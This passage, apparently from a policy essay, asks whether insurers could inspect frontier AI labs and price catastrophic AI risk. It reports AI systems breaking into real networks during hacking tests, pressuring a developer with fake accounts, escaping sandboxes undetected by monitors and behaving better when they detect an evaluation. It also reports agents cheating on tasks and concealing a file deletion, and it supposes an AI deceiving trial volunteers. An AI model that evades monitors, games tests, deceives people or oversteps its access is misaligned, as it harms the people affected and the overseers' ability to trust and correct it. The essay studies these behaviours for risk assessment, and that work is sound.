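AIUC's largest policy would have been enough to pay for Arup's loss twice, but only about 3% of Anthropic's settlement. OpenAI's reported cover would have been enough for 20% of that settlement. These figures compare only amounts, because the policies would not necessarily cover the same kinds of loss.

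Anthropic could afford the $1.5 billion settlement anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the filing that the company has about $131 billion on hand, so the settlement equals just over 1% of that. Anthropic has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, so it can't set aside all of that cash for lawsuits. Still, a lab that can pay a claim this large has little to fear from an insurer threatening to withdraw a few hundred million dollars of cover.

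### Why inspection stops at the deployer

Pressure from customers leads small AI companies to buy insurance but hardly affects frontier labs. A business choosing a customer-service agent can ask several sellers for proof of insurance and reject those without it, but it has only a handful of frontier models to choose from. CSIS reports that even large companies accept terms from the labs that they would refuse from any other kind of supplier.

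Labs' contract terms shift much of the risk onto deployers. OpenAI's standard business contract caps its liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Other labs offer similar terms, with an exception for intellectual property claims.

Suppose a hospital pays a lab $200,000 a year for a model, and the model's bad advice leads to $10 million in claims from injured patients. The hospital's insurer pays the $10 million. The insurer would normally take over the hospital's right to recover money from the lab, but the hospital's contract with the lab limits recovery to $200,000, or 2% of the loss. The patients did not sign the contract, so they could sue the lab directly if they could show it was at fault.

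The hospital's insurer has a strong reason to inspect how the hospital uses the model. It could require a doctor to check the advice and refuse to renew the policy if the hospital didn't comply. But the insurer has no contract with the lab and no right to examine how the lab trained the model. It may also be unable to test some of the most capable models, because labs restrict access to them. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that this secrecy, along with public tests that have become too easy, leaves insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

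Today's AI insurers therefore come closest to passing the four tests when they cover small AI companies and other deployers. They can detect some faults, they could lose up to $50 million on a customer, and they can demand safeguards from companies that need insurance to win contracts. They rarely inspect the frontier labs, where a dangerous model would be built.

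## Could an insurer's inspectors tell a safe lab from a dangerous one?

Even if a frontier lab gave an insurer's inspectors full access in order to get coverage, the inspectors would still have to work out which of the things they saw made an accident more likely. Boiler inspectors learned this by examining thousands of similar machines and studying the wreckage of the ones that burst. AI inspectors would have only a handful of labs to compare.

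| | Steam boilers | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| How many there are to compare | Thousands of similar vessels | A few labs, each with several models |
| How fast they change | Corrosion usually took months or years | A lab may replace its best model within months |
| Why they fail | Engineers knew the main causes by 1870 | Researchers still disagree |
| Failures to learn from | Dozens of explosions a year in Britain alone | Some smaller incidents, but almost no catastrophic losses |
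| How they respond to a test | The same way as in normal use | Sometimes differently from normal use |

Accident records would be nearly useless for telling labs apart. Suppose a careful lab has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careless one has a 2% chance. If an insurer starts out thinking a lab is equally likely to be either kind, then after ten years without a catastrophe it should still think there is a 46% chance that the lab is careless.

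When insurers lack claims data, they can try to model how an accident would happen. Trout notes that this costs more than using past claims and is inherently speculative, so insurers mostly do it for risks that could cause very large losses. Modeling works better when people agree about the cause of an accident. Boiler inspectors, for example, knew that corrosion thinned a plate until ordinary pressure could burst it. People don't yet agree about why AI models misbehave.

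In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 when the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Better training might have fixed the problem, or the newer models might have detected that they were being tested. An insurer should offer a discount only if the training fixed the problem.

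### What inspectors could examine

An inspector could find some of a lab's weaknesses before they cause harm, much as one can find a corroded plate before it fails. For example, too many employees may be able to copy a model's weights. The inspector can count those employees, or hire hackers to try to steal the weights.

An inspector could also check the barriers around a test environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. An inspector could have found that connection without having to explain why the models acted as they did.

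The same episode shows the value and limits of incident logs. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of model activity and found three of the four break-ins. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, the company noticed a set of transcripts that its search had missed, including one that contained the fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious.

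Logs record real failures, so they are better evidence than a lab's written promises. But an inspector who relied on Anthropic's July list would have missed a quarter of the known cases, and nobody could read 481 million transcripts unaided. The inspector would probably need an AI model to search them, perhaps one built by the lab under inspection.

Inspectors could also test how well a lab monitors its models in use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that companies commonly have one AI model monitor another by reading the other's actions and written reasoning. An inspector can stage bad behaviour and count how often the monitor catches it.

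UK AISI ran an experiment like this with a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that researchers asked the model to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can do. The monitor had access only to the model's actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the model's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64% of the new model's total. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of all runs there ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

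That is a useful measurement, but it would soon go out of date. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind UK AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. For instance, without writing down its working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. If a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, a monitor that reads its written reasoning has less evidence to work with.

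Release decisions and staff reporting channels are proxies that may indicate danger but don't cause harm by themselves. An inspector could check release records to see whether managers launched a model that had failed one of the lab's own safety tests, which would be a bad sign. Staff reports are harder to interpret, because a year with no reported safety concerns could mean that the lab is safe or that employees are afraid to speak.

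Proxies can be good enough for an insurer. Michigan's insurers also used a proxy, the age of a fuel tank, and leaks apparently fell. But they had evidence from thousands of leaks that older tanks were riskier. Nobody has similar evidence that labs with good reporting channels have fewer accidents.

Tests of the models themselves fall somewhere in between. They directly measure how a model behaves during the test, but the insurer will pay for harm the model causes outside it.

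### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave better because it is being inspected, a problem boiler inspectors did not have. In 96% of cases in one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

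A model may suspect a test and still behave as it would have anyway, so the 96% figure does not mean that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently in 96% of cases. Anthropic's own audit tried to measure something closer to the real concern. Investigators used tools that partly reveal what is going on inside a model, and an AI judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that this happened in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic did not publish how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

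A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Some prompts began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Share of runs with a shortcut | Without the line | With the line |
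|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

An inspector who used only the prompts with the extra line would conclude that Fable 5.2 cheated less than a seventh as often as the older model. Without the line, it cheated about three fifths as often. An insurer that based its discount on the first comparison would make it far too large. The work took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

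Inspectors can't correct for this just by assuming that every model is worse than it looks. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) re-created UK AISI's July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. In those cases, believing it was in a test may have made the model behave worse. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

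Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought the scenario wasn't real. This seems right, because a model that can mistake real people for simulated ones is dangerous whatever its reasons. A clean result is harder to trust. When UK AISI tested two other Anthropic models, neither spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but the institute could not rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the test.

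Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators therefore need to look inside the models as well as at their answers. Boiler inspectors reached a similar view after finding that a corroded boiler could pass a pressure test. An inspector inside a boiler could test the metal by striking it with a hammer, but the tools for looking inside a model give results that are still much harder to interpret. In Anthropic's audit, another AI model did the scoring.

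### What the tests can still show

Even so, test results differ too much between models for an insurer to ignore them. In December 2026 the AI security start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own safety tests, one of which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

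Here are the results for eight of the 20 models, from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
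| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX's AI division | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating of this kind has already led to a serious incident. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were looking for the answers to a test. InternetUA also mentions research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously.

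The test distinguishes between products better than between labs. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, a much wider gap than that between the best models from OpenAI and Google. An insurer covering all of Google's AI business would need to know how many people used each model, and for what.

Different tests can also give conflicting results. Gray Swan gives Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 the same score, but on a benchmark that peralice helped to develop, Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2 (30% against 10%). Both results could be right, because the tests use different tasks. An insurer that wanted to base premiums on the difference would first have to decide which tasks were more like the ones that could lead to a claim. It would also have to worry that some models do well because they detect that they are being tested. Gray Swan keeps its questions private, which stops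 developers from training on them but doesn't stop models from detecting a test.

### How much could an insurer see?

Outside evaluators recently gained much better access to at least one lab. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic provided the six-member team with workspace and equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team can publish its conclusions and that Anthropic has no veto. But the company can require METR to remove some sensitive information.

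These terms are a big improvement on the previous ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed the company's August report. The reviewers saw only the report itself, and Anthropic could have blocked their review or removed any part of it, though it did neither.

Anthropic also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic looks for expertise in how tests can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to have the values its developers want.

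METR has already shown why close access matters. In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below a factor of two and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. An insurer that wanted to know how quickly its risk was changing would have learned more from the private report.

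METR then made its own estimate, which took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

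An insurer could easily afford this sort of work. METR's staff spent about half a person-year on it. At $600,000 per person-year, that would cost about $320,000, less than 2% of the imaginary lab's $18 million premium. A full inspection would have to answer many more questions than how fast the models were improving, but the insurer could do ten times as much work for less than a fifth of the premium.

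Getting access to a lab is the harder problem. Anthropic chose to admit METR and wants evaluators who hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its estimate. An insurer that earned a fifth of its premiums from one lab might not look independent enough. It might also struggle to demand access to a lab that could manage without its insurance.

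The insurer could hire a group like METR instead, as Weil suggests, but there are few such groups and they have ties to the industry. Trout and colleagues disclosed that Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, was formerly METR's chief operating officer and sat on its board. This overlap could help an insurer find experts but would make independent ones harder to find.

To get access, inspectors would have to keep much of what they learned confidential, which would limit how well the public could check their conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, since publishing a lab's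 methods could make the race between labs worse, but the redactions mean that readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

Outsiders would probably learn even less from an insurer than from METR, which was at least allowed to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. An insurer's report would normally go only to the insurer and perhaps its reinsurers. Both the insurer and the lab would have reasons to keep it private, because it might help competitors or victims looking for evidence of negligence. The insurer could still act on what it found, but other labs could not learn from the report the way engineers learned from Marten's published accounts of explosions, and outsiders could not tell whether the insurer had been too lenient.

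Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. Insurers are used to some disclosure, since they already file their prices and policy wordings with state regulators. A government could also let a regulator see evidence withheld from the public. But a disclosure law would have to deal with the same trade secrets that Anthropic asked METR to remove.

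### Pricing one lab against another

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could use any of this to set accurate premiums for individual AI companies. They accept that insurers could probably price coverage for self-driving cars, because crashes are visible and common enough to count. Losses from general-purpose models are harder to count. If a criminal uses one to write malware, for example, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved, so the insurer of the lab that built the model would have no record of the loss.

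They also think most insurers lack the staff to inspect AI systems and would face pressure to keep assessments light, as cyber insurers did. Even expert inspectors would struggle to decide what to recommend, because there is little agreement on how to make these systems safe beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing.

How much this matters depends on how often the inspectors would be wrong. Suppose half of all labs are careful, with expected claims of $5 million a year each, and half are careless, with expected claims of $15 million each. Inspectors rate each lab as careful or careless, and the insurer sets its premium at the average expected claims of all labs with the same rating.

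| How often the rating is right | Premium if rated careful | Premium if rated careless | Average saving for a lab that becomes careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than a coin toss) | $10 million | $10 million | $0 |
| 70% | $8 million | $12 million | $1.6 million |
| 90% | $6 million | $14 million | $6.4 million |
| 100% | $5 million | $15 million | $10 million |

Becoming careful reduces a lab's expected claims by $10 million, however accurate the inspectors are. But if the inspectors are right 70% of the time, the lab saves only $1.6 million on its premium. Their mistakes weaken the incentive in two ways. The insurer trusts the ratings less, so it charges more similar prices, and a lab that improves might still get the bad rating. Moderately accurate inspectors could therefore lead to prices that reward safety very little.

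Trout's main reply is that an insurer can require a safeguard without knowing exactly how much it reduces risk. For instance, it could refuse to cover an AI company that doesn't protect its agents against malicious instructions hidden in web pages. This avoids the problem in the table, because the inspector only has to check that the safeguard is there and working. Anthropic's four break-ins suggest an obvious condition for labs, which is to have someone verify before each hacking test that the test environment is isolated from the internet.

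This reply is convincing for known problems with known fixes, but it does not help much where experts disagree about the fix. An insurer could require a lab to test whether its models deceive people, but nobody can yet say which results would be good enough. The lab might then satisfy the policy without becoming safer.

Trout also argues that crude premiums can limit how much risky activity a lab undertakes, even if they don't reward care. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that insurers can base premiums on a company's size and industry, but they disagree with Trout about how much good this would do. Crude premiums could miss important differences. The model that cheated most in Gray Swan's test was one of Google's Flash models, which are its smaller, cheaper ones, so a premium based on computing power would be low for it. But a smaller model may also be able to do less damage, so the low premium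 would not necessarily be wrong.

Weil's surcharge for uncertainty would in effect charge labs for secrecy. In the example, an insurer with perfect inspectors could let each lab choose whether to be inspected. Careful labs would agree and pay $5 million. The insurer could then infer that the labs that refused were careless and charge them $15 million without inspecting them.

This depends on careful labs expecting the inspection to show that they are careful. If the ratings were no better than chance, a lab would gain nothing by letting inspectors in. A careful lab might also refuse for fear that its methods would leak to a rival. The surcharge would still give labs a reason to make their systems easier to assess, for example by keeping complete logs or by giving evaluators the deeper access that Apollo Research wants. That could make the inspectors better over time.

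### Where inspectors would be most reliable

Inspectors would do best with dangers that someone had already thought of. Trout finds that insurers have priced some poorly understood risks, such as nuclear accidents, fairly well once they knew what to worry about. They did much worse with risks they had not considered, including the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the long business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic, which governments did not foresee either. Trout suggests requiring AI insurers to search systematically for new threats. That would help, but a model might still fail in a way that nobody had imagined.

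On the evidence so far, an insurer's inspectors could detect some of the dangers at a frontier lab. With access like METR's, they could probably identify a lab with poor security, badly isolated test environments or monitors that miss obvious misconduct. They could also find models that cheat far more often than others. Inspectors would not need a record of past catastrophes to recognise these dangers.

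Inspectors could not yet confirm that a lab was safe. If a model attacks people in a test, they have found a problem, but a model may behave well only because it has detected that it is being tested. An insurer would therefore have better evidence for refusing cover or demanding a repair than for giving a discount for clean results.

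## What happens when losses are too large or too correlated to insure?

Even if its inspectors judged every AI lab correctly, an insurer would have limited money. In a trillion-dollar disaster, the policy limit would cap the insurer's losses, but most of the victims would get nothing from the policy.

### What makes a risk insurable

In 1982 the insurance scholar Baruch Berliner set out nine criteria for deciding whether insurers can cover a risk. Biener, Eling and Wirfs (2015), in *Insurability of Cyber Risk*, explain what each one requires. Frontier labs do badly on several of them:

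| Criterion | What an insurer needs | How frontier labs compare |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that are independent and fairly predictable | Poorly, because labs use similar methods and share weaknesses |
| Maximum loss | No single event that could bankrupt it | Poorly, unless the policy limits the payout |
| Average loss | Moderate claims | Well for most lawsuits so far, but nobody knows for serious accidents |
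| Number of losses | Enough claims each year for them to average out | Poorly, because there are few labs and almost no catastrophes |
| Information | Customers who don't know far more than it does, and who stay careful | Poorly |
| Premium | A price that covers its costs and that customers can afford | Fairly well, because the largest labs are rich |
| Cover limits | Limits high enough for customers to accept | Poorly for catastrophes |
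| Public policy | Cover that does not encourage crime or offend social values | Mostly well |
| Law | Stable rules that allow the cover | Cover is legal, but courts are still working out what labs owe |

These criteria are matters of degree, and Trout points out that much depends on how much risk insurers are willing to take. Biener and colleagues applied the criteria to hacking and other computer failures, using records of 994 losses up to 2009. They found too little data, customers who knew much more than their insurers, and losses that could spread between firms, although only 16.8% of the recorded incidents were linked to a loss at another firm. The cyber insurance market grew anyway, but insurers kept coverage limits low and excluded many of the worst events.

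Leung and colleagues applied six criteria for insurability to individual AI risks. Hallucination met all six. A failure at a major AI provider that hit thousands of businesses at once failed three: the losses would not be independent, they would have no clear upper limit, and no premium would suit both the insurer and the customer. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers might absorb one very large AI loss, but could not easily price a provider's mistake that caused "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

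Frontier AI presents insurers with three problems. A disaster could cost more than all private insurers own. Many customers could suffer losses at once, so that even modest policies add up to more than their insurer can pay. And some disasters would leave no working courts to enforce claims, or no survivors to collect payment. More capital would help with the first two problems, but it can't compensate anyone after human extinction.

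### When losses strike together

Suppose an insurer sells 100 policies of $100 million each, each with a 1% chance per year of a claim for the full amount. The insurer will pay an average of $100 million a year. To decide how much to hold in reserve, it also needs to know how far a bad year could exceed that average.

If the claims are independent, the standard formula for repeated chances gives the answer:

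*chance of exactly k claims = C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100 − k)*

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k policies out of 100. The chance of no claims in a year is 36.6%. The chance of one is 37.0%, of two 18.5%, of three 6.1% and of four 1.5%. These add up to 99.7%, so an insurer with $400 million could pay every claim in more than 99.5% of years. With $300 million, it could do so in 98.2% of years.

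Now suppose all 100 customers depend on the same AI model, and a single flaw in it would trigger every policy. Each customer still has a 1% chance of a loss, and the insurer's average payment is still $100 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. To have a 99.5% chance of surviving any given year, it needs the whole $10 billion.

Somebody has to put up that money, and investors want a return for risking it. If they want 8% a year, the shared flaw makes the same amount of cover almost seven times as expensive:

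| | Average claims a year | Capital needed to survive 99.5% of years | Total premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent policies of $100 million | $100 million | $400 million | $132 million |
| 5 independent policies of $2 billion | $100 million | $2 billion | $260 million |
| 100 policies of $100 million with one shared flaw | $100 million | $10 billion | $900 million |

(The premiums cover average claims and the investors' return, but not the insurer's other expenses.)

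The middle row is closer to a pool of frontier labs. Five customers are too few for losses to average out. Even if the labs' accidents are independent, there is a 4.9% chance that at least one of the five will make a claim in a given year. The insurer must therefore be able to pay a full $2 billion claim, which requires five times as much capital as the 100 small policies.

A solvency standard like 99.5% can also miss the rarest events. Suppose the shared flaw strikes only once in 1,000 years, and independent accidents make up the rest of each customer's 1% risk. An insurer with $400 million would still survive about 99.7% of years. When the shared flaw struck, the insurer's owners would lose their $400 million and somebody else would bear the other $9.6 billion. The 1-in-250-year loss that Trout mentions as a common benchmark for insurers would not include this event either.

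*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report from AIUC, describes several ways in which AI losses could become linked. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a bad update from one could affect a large part of the economy. A trick that defeats one lab's safeguards may also work on its rivals' models. AI agents from different companies could set one another off, as trading programs have done in sudden stock market crashes. A court ruling could raise the expected claims against every lab on the same day. Unexpected changes in the law helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

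Some features of the industry make simultaneous losses less likely. Most companies that build AI applications keep a second provider ready, and developers often fix newly discovered weaknesses quickly. Trout and colleagues knew of no major loss caused by an attack on a weakness common to all models. But an AI disaster that frightened investors could reduce the value of an insurer's investments just as the claims came in. AI companies account for roughly three quarters of the rise in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since ChatGPT appeared.

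Insurers usually limit such losses in the contract. *Risk You Can Price, Uncertainty You Cannot*, an article from the large reinsurer Gen Re, gives the example of an insurer with 10,000 cyber policies, each with a $2 million limit, and $150 million a year in premiums. In an ordinary year, it pays about 200 claims averaging $250,000, or $50 million in total. But 4,000 of its customers use the same AI coding assistant. If somebody corrupted the assistant so that it put a hidden weakness into all their software, the insurer could owe $8 billion.

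Nothing like this has happened, so the insurer can't estimate how likely it is. But it can cap each policy's payout for losses from a shared software supplier at $100,000. The same event would then cost it at most $400 million, or 267% of a year's premiums. Gen Re notes that many cyber reinsurance contracts stop paying at about 300% of premiums, so the insurer might be able to pass much of the loss on to reinsurers.

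This keeps the insurer in business, but each affected customer now has only 5% of its previous cover. The insurer also stands to lose only 5% as much if the coding assistant is unsafe, so it has much less reason to have anyone inspect it.

### How much money insurers have

These figures compare the money available for a catastrophe with what some past catastrophes cost:

| Amount | What it is |
|---|---|
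| $500 million | Roughly where Trout expects insurers to stop offering a lab cover for catastrophes |
| $20 billion | Trout's estimate of the most that one company can insure, using several policies |
| $32.5 billion | What insurers paid for the attacks of September 11, 2001, in 2001 dollars |
| $1.1 trillion | The surplus of all American property and casualty insurers |
| $16 trillion | An estimate of what COVID-19 cost the United States |

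An insurer's surplus is what it owns beyond what it expects to owe. The $1.1 trillion also has to cover hurricanes and other losses to insured houses, cars and factories, so only a small part of it could back AI policies. Weil, who cites the $16 trillion figure, thinks an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. A $16 trillion loss would be about 15 times the entire surplus and 800 times the most that one company can insure.

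Private insurers would probably offer labs far less than $20 billion of cover. After talking to insurers, Trout concluded that a few might offer a lab several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit. At those rates, the imaginary lab's $500 million policy would cost $30 million to $50 million a year instead of $18 million. Trout expects no insurer to volunteer cover much above $500 million. A government that wanted each lab to carry $2 billion would have to persuade the labs to form a mutual or force insurers into a pool.

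Trout and colleagues use a rougher threshold of $50 billion. They expect private insurers to offer limited cover for events below that amount and almost none for events above it. The 2024 CrowdStrike failure, in which a security company's faulty update disabled computers around the world, falls below the threshold. They call the worst AI catastrophes "all but uninsurable" by conventional private markets.

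Insurers can raise some extra money with catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a trust and receive high interest. If a specified disaster happens, they lose some or all of the money and the insurer uses it to pay claims. These bonds are expensive because the trust must hold the full amount from the start, and they supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover. Investors would also need someone to assess the lab before they could judge what interest rate to accept, so the bonds would not remove the need for inspectors.

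### How insurers priced earlier catastrophes

Insurers that cover catastrophes also have to set premiums, usually with very few past cases to go on. Trout looked at how they had done with terrorism, pandemics, nuclear accidents and large cyberattacks.

The worst failure was in terrorism insurance. Before September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, even though earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The September 11 attacks did about $80 billion of damage. Afterwards, insurers excluded terrorism or charged far more to cover it. Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

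Trout and colleagues report that the sudden loss of cover halted large construction projects and grounded airlines, because many bank loans required borrowers to have insurance that they could no longer buy. They worry that insurers could abandon AI in the same way, because insurers also provide most of today's cover for AI agents unintentionally and without charging for it. In their worst case, a catastrophe that did $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers withdrew at the same time.

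COVID-19 affected insurers very differently. Life insurers already planned for epidemics using records of earlier ones, and some regulators made them hold capital for that purpose; they came through fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not expected governments to close shops and restaurants for months. Many believed their policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled that the wording did not.

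Nuclear insurers' estimate of how often reactors would fail proved better than the government's. American Nuclear Insurers also has no American competitor, so it can expect to collect premiums for decades and gradually recoup a big loss. Most insurers do have competitors, and have to worry that customers will leave if they raise prices after a disaster.

Cyber insurers have mostly remained profitable through large attacks and failures, partly because they paid for little of the damage. The CrowdStrike failure cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, while total American losses were probably in the tens of billions. Forecasts of worse events show a similar gap. One 2023 study estimated that a 1-in-250-year cyber catastrophe would cause $30 billion of insured losses in the United States. Another 2023 study estimated that a severe attack could cost the American economy $1.1 trillion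 over five years. The two studies describe different events, so dividing one figure by the other wouldn't give the insured share, but insurers expect others to bear most of the cost.

These cases support Trout's view that insurers can price dangers they have thought of. But the nuclear and cyber insurers sold policies with strict limits, so their record is little evidence of whether anyone could sensibly price a whole catastrophe.

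### Sharing the bill

The nuclear industry splits very large losses into layers. Under the Price-Anderson Act, insurers pay for roughly the first $500 million of an accident, according to Trout and colleagues, and the owners of all the reactors must together pay for about the next $13 billion. The government is responsible for anything beyond that. The owners contribute their share only after an accident.

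This arrangement made private insurers confident enough to enter the market, and Trout and colleagues report that the government has so far made a small profit from the scheme. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends clear liability and compulsory insurance for AI on the same model, alongside ordinary regulation.

The main objection is that Price-Anderson caps what the industry can owe. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes. Take the lab that could spend $200 million a year to cut its chance of causing $100 billion of harm from 1% to 0.5%. If its liability stopped at $13.5 billion, the safeguard would save it an average of only $67.5 million a year, so it would have no financial reason to buy it.

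Trout replies that a high enough cap should do little harm, because labs and insurers probably can't do much more for safety once the sum at stake is very large. That may be true of a lab that has already bought every safeguard it knows of, but it seems less likely for a lab deciding whether to delay a valuable new model, because a larger possible loss could still change its decision.

Weil prefers shared residual liability. If one lab caused a catastrophe that it couldn't pay for, every other frontier lab would owe part of the remaining bill. Five labs that could each pay $200 billion could together cover $1 trillion of harm, and each would have a strong reason to want the others to be careful.

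However, the money might not be available when victims needed it. Much of a lab's wealth depends on what investors expect it to earn in the future, and a disaster caused by one lab's AI could make them abandon all of the labs. The labs would also struggle to check on one another. A power company can let a competitor's engineers inspect its reactor without losing much business, but a lab that showed a rival how it trained its models might lose its lead. Without that access, a careful lab could owe billions for a danger at a rival lab that it had no way to discover.

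Public reinsurance would use taxpayers' money to cover some of these losses. After the September 11 attacks, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government shares the cost of very large terrorism losses with the insurance industry. This commitment brought insurers back into the terrorism market. The act limits total payouts to $100 billion a year, but Weil says Congress could change that limit for AI.

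But Trout and colleagues call the scheme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged carelessness. An AI insurer with the same protection would have less to lose from a catastrophe and so less reason to pay for a thorough inspection. In return for its promise, the government could, for example, charge a fee or require labs to meet security standards. It could also give insurers summary results from its secret tests of whether models can help people build weapons, since no private inspector could produce those results.

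### Charging for the risk in advance

Governments already insure the public against AI catastrophes in a sense, because they would have to help after one even if nobody had paid them a premium. Trout has proposed that the state openly become the insurer of last resort and charge labs a premium for the risks that private insurers can't cover. A lab would then pay every year for the danger it created, and could pay less by reducing it. Nobody could collect on a policy against human extinction, so the premium for that risk would in effect be a tax. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) suggests using the money to match contributions to safety research.

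Charging a lab premiums before any disaster is one of the few remedies that would still work for harms after which nobody could receive compensation. The weakness is that the right premium is hard to set. If a lab had a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $16 trillion catastrophe, a fair premium would be $16 billion a year, but at 0.01% it would be $1.6 billion. Experts disagree about these probabilities by much more than a factor of ten. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* accepts that a government agency would find such estimates costly and would struggle to learn what the labs know. The agency would also lack a private insurer's financial incentive to get the price right.

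Weil would instead have courts set the charge after a near miss. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives people into joining, and some suffer serious side effects. The victims could bring an ordinary lawsuit for their injuries. But the incident also shows that the system will deceive people in ways its makers never intended, and a more capable system with the same fault might do far more harm. Weil would add punitive damages to make the company pay for the risk of that larger disaster.

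The size of the extra payment would depend on how many near misses we should expect for every catastrophe:

*extra damages per near miss = cost of the catastrophe ÷ number of near misses per catastrophe*

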